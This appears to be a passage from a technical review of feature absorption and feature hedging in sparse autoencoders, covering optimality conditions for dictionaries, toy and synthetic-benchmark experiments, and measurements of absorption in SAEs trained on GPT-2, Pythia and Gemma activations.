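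Plascencia tested whether trained autoencoders reach such optimal dictionaries. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the experiments varied how many of the 128 possible pairs were nested. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder vectors, then another 3,300 with a faster training method. None recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. In the first 200, the reconstructions were nearly perfect but used 12 to 28 times as many active latents as the true features would require. The cosine similarity between a typical feature and its best-matching latent was only about 0.47 to 0.73.

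Nesting can't be the main cause of this failure, because the autoencoders did just as badly when all the features were independent. Plascencia suggests several possible reasons why the theorem did not carry over, including the single-step encoder, the large number of features and the path that training takes. Absorption would also have reduced the sparsity penalty only slightly on this data. Each nested child was on in only one input in 1,024, so at equal strengths the reduction per pair was about a fiftieth of that in Chanin and colleagues' example. The strengths of parent and child varied independently between 1 and 2, so the parent could be as little as half as strong as the child, which limits exact absorption to δ = 0.5.

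## Which sets of features an optimal dictionary can contain

Chanin and colleagues compared particular dictionaries on data with known features. Dorrell derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet whatever the data, even if the data do not come from sparse or independent features. The main condition concerns what each latent does while another is off. A strictly nested pair of latents can meet it only if both point in the same direction.

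### What one latent does while another is off

Dorrell studies dictionary learning without an encoder. For each activation vector x, the optimiser can choose any non-negative latents z, and it minimises the average of

‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The columns of W are the decoder vectors, each of length 1, and b is a constant vector, the bias.

At an optimum, no small change lowers the loss. If the decoder vectors of latents 1 and 2 have cosine c, we can add a small multiple ε of the first vector to the second and lower z₁ by εz₂ without changing the reconstruction. This reduces the average activation of latent 1 by ε × mean(z₂). But it also lengthens the second decoder vector by about εc, and rescaling that vector to length 1 raises the average activation of latent 2 by εc × mean(z₂). The total average activation therefore falls by ε(1 − c) × mean(z₂).

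The change runs into trouble if latent 2 is ever on while latent 1 is off, because z₁ cannot be negative. The dictionary could avoid this by raising z₁ on every input and adjusting the bias, but that costs ε times the largest value of z₂ while latent 1 is off. If the original dictionary is optimal, the saving cannot exceed this cost. Shifting work the other way gives a lower limit, so

smallest z₂ ≤ (1 − c) × mean(z₂) ≤ largest z₂

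Here the smallest and largest values are those z₂ takes while latent 1 is off, and the mean is over all inputs. Since c lies between −1 and 1, the middle term is at most twice the mean.

In the following examples every feature is on or off at strength 1. Dogs appear in 25% of inputs, and every other feature in 5%:

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Values of latent 2 while latent 1 is off | Cosines that pass |
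|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature | An independent feature | 0 and 1 | All |
| Labrador | Poodle | 0 and 1 | All |
| Labrador | Dog | 0 and 1 | All |
| Dog | Labrador | 0 only | Only 1 |

In the last row, the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so (1 − c) × 0.05 has to equal zero, which would require the two decoder vectors to be identical. At any other angle between them, moving some of the dog direction into the labrador latent lowers the loss, which is the first step towards absorption.

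Full absorption satisfies the condition because its two latents are mutually exclusive, with one firing on labradors and the other on all other dogs. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is dogs without a latent of their own. In small experiments with two latents, training mixed the features only at the angles where the condition implies mixing.

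With more than two latents, the condition applies to all of them together. For a given latent, list 1 − c for each of the others. Then, for every input on which that latent is off, list the others' activations, each divided by its mean. The first list must be a weighted average of the lists for these inputs. In geometric terms, it must lie in their convex hull. For mutually exclusive on/off categories with frequencies qⱼ, this means that

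Σⱼ≠ₖ qⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ) ≤ 1 for every category k

as long as some inputs belong to no category. For ten breeds that each appear in 0.5% of inputs, the sum is at most 0.09, so the breeds pass however their directions are arranged. Perpendicular categories always pass unless they cover every input.

These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. One input with a labrador but no dog can be enough for the nested pair to satisfy them. Suppose one labrador in 100 were such an exception and the penalty were 0.01 per unit of activation. Moving a tenth of the dog direction into the labrador latent would still reduce the penalty by about nine times as much as it increased the reconstruction error, so the separate latents would satisfy the conditions without being optimal.

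### A child without a latent of its own

A small dictionary may have a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". Dorrell derives a second condition for such cases, which concerns the residual, the part of an activation vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. If "labrador" is always off when the dog latent is off, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network.

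Tilting the dog latent's decoder vector slightly towards "labrador" reduces the error on labradors in proportion to the tilt. The error on other dogs grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small tilt always lowers the total error. At the frequencies in the table, and ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best single latent points in roughly the direction w_dog + 0.24w_lab. It fires at 1.20 on labradors and 0.97 on other dogs. Its expected squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.05 for a latent along w_dog. Researchers call this mixing of correlated features *feature hedging*.

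An optimal dictionary can more easily leave features in the residual if they are not nested. Dorrell finds that it may leave out a feature that varies widely enough while each latent is off, and that a larger λ relaxes this requirement. A nested pair therefore causes problems whether or not the child has its own latent. If it does, the parent's direction moves into that latent, and if it doesn't, the child's direction moves into the parent's latent.

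### Why a dictionary may prefer combinations

Independent features pass Dorrell's test, but the test covers only small changes to the dictionary, so a very different dictionary may have a lower loss. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) gives an example with three features. Two are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while the third is rare. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature. It could also have one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, and leave out the third.

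Suppose the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activation. When the first two features occur together, one latent for the combination lowers the total activation from 2 to about 1.41, as it did for labradors. If the two occur together in 10% of inputs, the dictionary with the combination has the lower loss when the third feature appears in less than about 0.6% of inputs. A researcher would then find an interpretable latent for the combination but no latent for the rare feature.

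This argument does not require nesting. Till uses it to explain why dictionaries have separate latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, even though the network might have one feature for the word and another for the subject. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* followed up the argument with experiments on artificial features.

Till proposes adding a penalty on the cosines between decoder vectors, since a latent for a combination overlaps with the latents for its parts. A reader who tried a version on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. This result doesn't show that the latents match the network's features. If the network's directions for related concepts overlap, as the vectors for animals and birds seem to, the penalty could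 push the latents away from those directions.

### Dictionaries of unlimited width

A larger dictionary has room for the rare feature, but also for more latents that represent combinations of features. When two latents with different directions fire on an input, a single latent along their sum can replace them with less total activation. So with unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary has at most one active latent per input.

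Two inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the bias b, so that x − b has the same direction for both. Dorrell shows that for very small λ, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the inputs. Inputs within a distance λ of b activate no latent. An optimal dictionary then needs one latent for each distinct ray from b to the remaining inputs.

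In the example with labradors and other dogs, three quarters of the inputs contain neither feature, so b lies at the point for those inputs. Two rays lead from it, one to labradors and one to other dogs. The two latents of full absorption are therefore optimal even if the dictionary has room for more. But if a dog can have any combination of ten attributes, there are 1,024 rays, and if the strengths of the features vary separately, the number of rays is unlimited. Dorrell also trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data, and only four latents became active, one for each arm.

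Some features vary continuously, like the position of a month in the year. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with an L1 penalty learned to reconstruct points on a circle. Covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, lowered the loss slightly. For exact reconstruction with ideal activations, the average total activation is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The gains shrink quickly, but adding latents to the circle may still reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature would.

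Ordinary encoders limit this process. In the comments on Till's post, a reader pointed out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every input with one latent. Till replied that a single-layer encoder could not stop latents from firing on nearby directions unless all inputs had the same length. For example, suppose inputs vary in length from 1 to 2 and a latent's encoder vector points along the latent's own direction. If the latent fires on that direction at length 1, it also fires at length 2 on every direction within 60°. Points on a circle around the origin all have the same length, so the circle avoids this problem.

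Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about large dictionaries. Their theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is on whenever the parent is on. It guarantees that a dictionary with m latents has a latent for the parent and one for each child if the family's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all families outside the m/3 most common. A latent counts as a match for a feature if it fires on nearly the same inputs.

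The theorem is compatible with Dorrell's result because it concerns a different objective. Peng and colleagues minimise only the reconstruction error and allow as many active latents per input as there are active features, so merging a parent and child into one latent gives no advantage. They also exclude dictionaries with nearly parallel decoder vectors, which rules out having a latent for every direction in the data.

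The theorem also depends on their assumption that parent and child strengths vary enough for a child to be much stronger than its parent. A labrador latent that included the dog direction would then often add too much of it. But in the example with on/off features, the two latents of full absorption reconstruct every input exactly without a general dog latent, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

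### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, which other researchers had trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using web pages from the OpenWebText collection. The test used about 65,000 tokens from the same collection. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

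This agrees with the prediction that training removes nested pairs, but the test is easy to pass. For example, if a latent is active on 0.5% of tokens and perpendicular to its possible parent, the pair passes when the latent fires just once while the parent is off, even at a two-hundredth of its usual strength. A general latent that missed one instance of a specific concept through noise would therefore pass as easily as one that absorption had turned off on every instance. About two thirds of the dictionary's latents were also active too rarely for either test, probably including those for specific concepts such as dog breeds.

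To see whether the test could fail at all, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, using the same text:

| Layer | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8, where it was trained | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

All the violations were strict nestings, but they had little to do with taxonomies of concepts. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs had the same parent, a latent that fired on each of the first 40 tokens of a passage. At layer 8 it fired on only 6% to 38% of those tokens. Its children were other latents that fired only early in a passage. At layer 10 the SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation, so the few violations there mean little.

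French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violating pairs, but English Wikipedia produced none. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as the name of a French newspaper. On French text, it fired so widely that it was on whenever a latent for words like "as" was on. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that responds to islands and beaches in English text.

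These pairs were not nested in the SAE's training data. One latent became the child of another on foreign text, but in English, 2,115 of its 2,129 activations occurred while that other latent was off. The condition can therefore help detect that an SAE no longer suits its data, but a violation does not show that the model's concepts form a hierarchy.

Dorrell tested larger sets of latents less thoroughly. For each data set, the search covered only the 25 latents closest to failing a pairwise test, each with up to 100 others. Dorrell found no violations in English, French or German text. On general code, two of the 25 latents failed in sets of 20 to 25 latents, even though every pair in those sets passed. The two failing latents fired on almost every indentation space, while the others in each set fired at different depths within the indentation.

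The test of residuals gave similar results. On web text and Wikipedia in all three languages, the residuals would have passed with a sparsity penalty only 19% to 35% as large as the one used in training. On code, passing required a penalty 1.0 to 1.9 times as large as the one used, and the highest ratio came from an SAE with only 768 latents. The latents responsible fired mostly on whitespace, so the SAEs had failed to explain structure in the code that their existing latents could have captured.

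### When one parent latent replaces several children

Children that occur together can favour a general latent over specific ones, the outcome that Zhang and colleagues call "absorption", in reverse of the usual meaning. In their model, a family has K children, and each is on with a fixed probability, independently of the others. No input contains the parent direction without a child. If k children are on, the parent's latent alone costs as much under an L0 penalty as one latent per child at

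λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Here α is the size of what is specific to each child. For α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the costs are:

| Active children (k) | Threshold for λ | One latent per child | Parent's latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

Mutually exclusive siblings are always in the first row, so they never reach a threshold. The formula could matter for features of whole passages, because a passage may mention several breeds.

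Even then, the formula compares only two dictionaries. A latent for the combination "labrador and poodle" would reconstruct both with a penalty of λ, less than either option in the table. Zhang and colleagues consider dictionaries that mix the parent with some child-specific directions, but not latents for combinations like those in Till's example. The threshold therefore does not identify the best dictionary if there is room for such latents.

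They first checked the threshold on artificial data with 30 combinations of K and α². For each combination, they found the penalty at which using the parent's latent gave a lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. This penalty was always within 5.3% of the prediction. The result mainly checks the arithmetic, because the simulation compared the same two losses they had used to derive the threshold. Trained TopK autoencoders were a stronger test, and in 12 of 16 cases they switched within one step of the predicted budget. The four exceptions all had 16 children, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside child-specific ones.

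Zhang and colleagues then tested public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of words from WordNet. Before the main test, they registered a prediction that families with a higher threshold would less often share a single strongest latent. Each input contained one family member, so k was 1 and the formula gave no threshold. They used the family size K instead.

The prediction failed, as Zhang and colleagues had required a correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 families and found +0.41. This was partly because any one latent is more likely to come first by chance in a small family, and small families also have higher thresholds in the substituted formula. After correcting for this chance effect, they found almost no correlation. Versions of the test on other activations from Pythia-160m and on the larger Pythia-410m also missed the target, with correlations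 of +0.12 and +0.49.

They next developed a different measure on the same 50 families. It compares how closely the decoder vectors match a family's shared direction with how closely they match its members' directions. With family size held fixed, the measure's correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then applied the method unchanged to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. These values did not appear in groups with randomly exchanged siblings.

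The new families are good evidence that the pattern did not come from choosing the measure after seeing the data. They are weaker evidence for the threshold itself, because the two layers required different definitions of the shared direction and the number of active children did not vary. Once family size is fixed, the estimated threshold depends only on α², the amount by which family members differ. The correlations therefore show that decoder vectors match the shared direction relatively better in families whose members are more alike.

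An intervention also failed to separate parents from children. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 made the parent category more likely in the model's output, and reversing the direction made it less likely. But adding child directions had the same median effect, raising the model's log-odds score by 0.052, while random directions had almost no effect.

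## Dictionaries trained on synthetic data with known hierarchies

The theory describes dictionaries with the lowest possible loss, but training may produce different ones. To check, researchers generate activation vectors from features they choose, train an SAE on those vectors, and compare each latent with the chosen features.

### The four-feature test

Chanin and colleagues represented four features as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was on in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and four latents on 100 million such inputs. The task is about as easy as it can be, because there is a latent for every feature and no superposition. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent.

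When one of the 5% features implied the 25% feature, as "labrador" implies "dog", the SAE learned full absorption for that pair. The dog latent's encoder gained a negative labrador component, and the labrador latent's decoder held the sum of the dog and labrador directions. Someone who checked only the dog latent's decoder direction and the inputs that activate the labrador latent would miss the absorption.

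### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues also relaxed two of the conditions. In one variant, the strength of "dog" varied slightly around 1. In another, 5% of labradors occurred without "dog". These are sample inputs and the resulting activations:

| Variant | "Dog" | "Labrador" | Dog latent | Labrador latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of "dog" varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
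| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 5% of labradors lack "dog" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first four rows fit the earlier formulas with δ = 0.78, so the labrador latent includes 78% of the dog direction. With a decoder vector of length 1, the labrador latent fires at √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27, and the dog latent adds the missing 0.22. If "dog" weakens to 0.9, the dog latent drops to 0.12, and below about 0.78 it turns off, so small differences in the strength of "dog" determine whether the dog latent fires on a labrador at all. The total activation on an ordinary labrador is 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption.

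When some labradors lack "dog", absorption is weaker. The activations fit a δ of about 0.32, and the dog latent still fires on ordinary labradors at two thirds of its usual strength. For a labrador without "dog", the reconstruction wrongly includes about 0.3 of the dog direction. With exceptions this common, the loss is lowest at a δ of about 0.3 when the sparsity penalty λ is 0.04, and at about 0.8 when λ is 0.08. A large enough penalty can therefore cause heavy absorption even when one feature does not always imply the other.

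The batch TopK autoencoder described earlier absorbed its parent feature when it was allowed slightly too few active latents for the features that were on. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features, and that allowing too many also produces mixed latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few. The TopK test therefore shows that absorption can occur when slightly too few latents are active, but not whether allowing slightly more would have prevented it.

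### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a dog latent whose encoder excludes labradors while its decoder points along the "dog" direction. A *tied* autoencoder cannot learn this combination because each latent uses the same vector to encode and decode. According to *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post on these experiments, a tied autoencoder recovers the nested pair in the four-feature setting.

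A tied dictionary can avoid interference between its latents only by keeping their vectors perpendicular. Suppose a tied dictionary without biases has one latent along w_dog and another along (w_dog + w_lab)/√2. On a labrador, both latents fire and the reconstruction contains the dog direction twice, which gives a squared error of 1. On any other dog, the second latent fires at 0.71 when it should be off, which gives a squared error of 0.5.

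But perpendicular vectors do not always match the true features. The vectors (w_dog − w_lab)/√2 and (w_dog + w_lab)/√2 are also perpendicular and reconstruct every input exactly. Their total activation is 1.41 on every dog, whatever its breed. At the rates in the four-feature test, their expected total activation is 0.354, compared with 0.30 for one latent per feature, so the sparsity penalty should favor the correct pair. If labradors made up more than about 41% of dogs, the wrong pair would have the lower total, so tying the weights works here partly because labradors are less common than that.

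The success did not carry over to a language model. *Broken Latents* trained tied autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and still found absorption or something similar. It then looked for an explanation in toy dictionaries with too many or too few latents.

Given eight latents for four independent features, an ordinary autoencoder learned a duplicate latent and one for a combination of two features. A tied autoencoder learned the four features and left the other latents unused. It also recovered nested features when it had more latents than features.

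An autoencoder with too few latents can mix hierarchical features together. In one test, a tied autoencoder had five latents for 20 features. When the features were independent, it learned the five whose omission would have increased reconstruction error the most. The researchers then made one of the unlearned features the parent of two learned ones. Each child's latent took on some of the parent's direction and a negative amount of the other child's. The negative amount probably corrects the reconstruction when both children are present, because the two latents together would otherwise add too much of the parent.

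These mixed latents fired weakly when only the parent feature was active and strongly when the child was active too. Penalising weak activations fixed them in the toy setting, though in one case the penalty left the most important feature without a latent. *Broken Latents* reports little success with the same penalty on language models, where the weak and strong activations may overlap too much to separate.

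### Feature hedging

A dictionary with too few latents can mix features even without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a single latent and two perpendicular features. The latent learns to detect feature A, which is on in 25% of inputs. Feature B has no latent of its own.

Suppose that the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever A is on. The reconstruction error is then lowest if the decoder bias b equals the average input without A, and the latent's decoder vector d equals the average change when A is present:

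b = P(B | not A) w_B

d = w_A + (P(B | A) − P(B | not A)) w_B

The latent therefore includes some of B unless the two features are independent. The formula predicts the sign of the mixing in all four of the experiments:

| Relation | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Predicted amount of B | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| B implies A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A plus some of B |
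| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A plus some of B, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some of B |

In the nested case, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of B as of A. This agrees with the ratio of 0.24 calculated earlier for a dog latent that can fire more strongly on labradors. In the independent case, the bias contained 0.2 of B, as the formula predicts.

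A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positively correlated pair. For that pair, a latent with some of B in its encoder also fires when B is on alone, which adds to the penalty. If B implies A, B is never on alone, so the mixture does not make the latent fire more often. If the correlation is negative, the negative component only reduces the latent's activation. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both correlated pairs perfectly, but for a nested pair the second latent leads to absorption.

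Mutually exclusive siblings are an extreme case of negative correlation. If ten equally common dog breeds each appear in 0.5% of inputs, a labrador latent should contain only about −0.005 of "poodle". This negative component is larger if the dictionary also has a dog latent that fires on every dog. One in nine non-labrador dogs is a poodle, so the dog latent contains about 0.11 of "poodle", and the labrador latent must contain about −0.11 to cancel it.

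To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso took trained SAEs and added 64 latents to each. They trained the original and extended versions further on the same text, then compared the old latents' decoder vectors. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the direction of a feature that now has its own latent. They measured how much of the difference between these vectors lay in the space spanned by the new latents and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

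On Gemma-2-2b, this measure was much higher for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Part of the decline comes from averaging over all the old latents, since adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Random directions may also be too weak a baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the new latents and the changes in the old ones may overlap for that reason alone.

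In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to respond to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Because "rel" also appears in links to other kinds of files, the old latent seems to have been a general one that included style sheet links as a specific case.

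### Absorption and hedging compared

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or budget | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | One for each feature | One for both features |
| Damage | Parent's encoder and child's decoder | Encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| In a wider dictionary | More common | Less common |

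For nested features, absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder, whereas hedging adds a positive amount. Both can affect the same latent. If a dictionary has latents for labradors and poodles but not for rarer breeds, its dog latent may fail to fire on labradors and poodles while including some of the directions of the rarer breeds. Making the dictionary narrower to reduce absorption would then increase hedging.

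Peng and colleagues predict that absorption should disappear in very large dictionaries. In their account, a small dictionary has one latent for a whole family of features, a medium-sized one has a latent for each combination of parent and child but none for the parent alone, and a large one has separate latents for the parent and each child. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with experiments on splitting and absorption. But their theory gives merged latents no advantage, whereas an L1 penalty does. With that penalty, having enough latents does not always prevent absorption, since the SAE in the four-feature test had one for every feature and still absorbed the parent.

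### Larger benchmarks

A toy model with four perpendicular features is very unlike a language model. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each feature above the bottom level has four mutually exclusive children. They recommend dictionaries with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, so the benchmark also tests for hedging.

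The trees also make absorption easier. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's and otherwise typically varies by only 10% to 15%, so a child's latent can usually carry most of the parent direction without adding too much of it.

No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The main score was F1, which is 1 only if a latent fires on every occurrence of its feature and never otherwise. The best design, which reached about 0.88, was a Matryoshka SAE, which requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information.

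Reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether an SAE had learned the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features.

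Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect scores to the SAEs and their training, since every feature in the benchmark is a linear direction. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from nesting. They repeated the test with deeper trees and got the same ranking of SAE designs, but both versions include trees, so comparing them doesn't show how the SAEs would score without nesting.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested features with no hierarchy. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs matched this in width and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. One of them, a batch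 TopK SAE, had latents close to only three features.

When some features were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Plascencia also found poor recovery with independent features. Poor recovery in heavy superposition is therefore not by itself evidence of absorption. The four-feature test is better evidence because the same SAE succeeded until one feature implied another.

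Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and used 60,000 activation vectors per task to check whether the scores agreed with the SAEs' true quality.

 

One common score, which measures how well removing latents eliminates a spurious association, ranked better SAEs lower at some settings. The most reliable score measured how well a few latents could classify inputs across 113 data sets. Chanin did not audit the standard absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

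### What depends on the choice of features

Researchers must choose the properties of artificial features without knowing how closely they match those of a language model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they cannot know how many features to include, or how much correlation, hierarchy and superposition to build in. They also warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

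The benchmark draws feature directions at random and then pushes them apart, so "labrador" is no closer to "poodle" than to "legal text". But in Gemma, the vectors for sibling concepts have clearly positive cosine similarities. Remedies such as tied weights favour perpendicular latents, and may do well in toy experiments because the features there are perpendicular too.

Sibling features in the synthetic data are also strictly exclusive, whereas a language model partway through a description might partly activate both "labrador" and "poodle". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add a softer form of exclusion. Each feature in their trees has at most one parent, though a real concept can have several.

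Whether a dictionary has failed depends on which features were chosen to generate the data. The nested pair in the four-feature test produces only three vectors: zero, w_dog and w_dog + w_lab. Two mutually exclusive features, "labrador" and "other dog", could produce the same vectors with the same frequencies if their directions were 45° apart. For a network with those features, the dictionary that Chanin and colleagues trained would have recovered the features perfectly. They could call the result absorption because they had built the data from "dog" and "labrador". In a language model, the activations alone cannot show which pair of features the model has.

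## Absorption measured in language-model dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying how SAEs represent the first letters of words. A program can check the first letter of any word, so researchers can tell when a letter's latent fails to activate on a word that starts with that letter.

### A task with known answers

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. Gemma does this well for both short and long words. The researchers then examined the activation vector at the position of the new word, using three tools:

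- **Linear probes.** For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the activation vectors of 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. A probe that works on new words shows that the activations contain the letter in a form that many words share.
- **k-sparse probes.** These classifiers see only k latents of an SAE. The researchers first trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those.
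- **Ablation.** They set one latent to zero and measured how much this lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other 25. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the ablated latent made a difference.

For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe's direction. Usually only one or two latents stood out, but no SAE's latents classified as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents had high precision and low recall: they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with many active latents, they had low precision and high recall.

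In layers 0 to 12, the average F1, which combines precision and recall, was highest when the SAE's L0, the number of latents active per token, was about 25 to 50. In later layers, the best L0 was about 50 to 100. The best L0 also differed between letters.

### The word "short"

One SAE for layer 3 has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" as an S word and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

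The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the probe's direction to the reconstruction.

Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's relative score for S by more than 6, enough to divide the odds of S over a typical other letter by about 400. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect could have come from other information about the word in latent 1085, so Chanin and colleagues removed the S probe direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the ablation. It no longer had a significant effect, so the model was relying on the latent's small S component to answer the question.

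Latents 6510 and 1085 behave like the dog and labrador latents in the artificial examples. Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a measurement error in the SAE, not a fact about how the model spells. The probe's success on words such as "short" supports this view because it shows the general direction is still present in the activations.

### The absorption rate

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues follow four steps for each letter:

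1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent, and add another whenever it raises the F1 of the k-sparse probe by more than 0.03. If a letter has separate upper-case and lower-case latents, both can count as main latents.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these words, using a random sample of 200 if there are more.
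4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

For example, suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S words and the main latents miss 100 of them. If 40 of the missed words have a clear absorbing latent, the absorption rate is 4%, although the latents miss 10% of the words.

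Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results with an F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, a cosine threshold from 0 to 0.05, or a lead from 0.5 to 3.0.

They think the rate is probably an underestimate. It excludes words for which several latents share the letter direction, since none of those latents might clearly exceed the others. It also excludes partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all.

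The method also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter information from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect, even if the latent has absorbed the letter direction.

### Width, sparsity and layer

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher for SAEs with about 65,000 latents than for those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. Both results agree with the theory, since a larger dictionary has room for more single-word latents, and combining a word with its first letter in one latent helps more when fewer latents can be active. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, and the letters most affected varied widely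 from one SAE to another.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak ran a replication on layer 12 with 16,000 latents and measured an absorption rate of 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The average was 3.2%. Increasing L0 therefore greatly reduces absorption in these SAEs, but it also makes the letter latents fire on many wrong words.

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU autoencoders, so Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, with an L1 penalty for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK versions for Llama 3.2 1B. All of these SAEs also showed absorption, so it isn't limited to one model or one kind of SAE. The researchers trained too few to compare the designs in detail.

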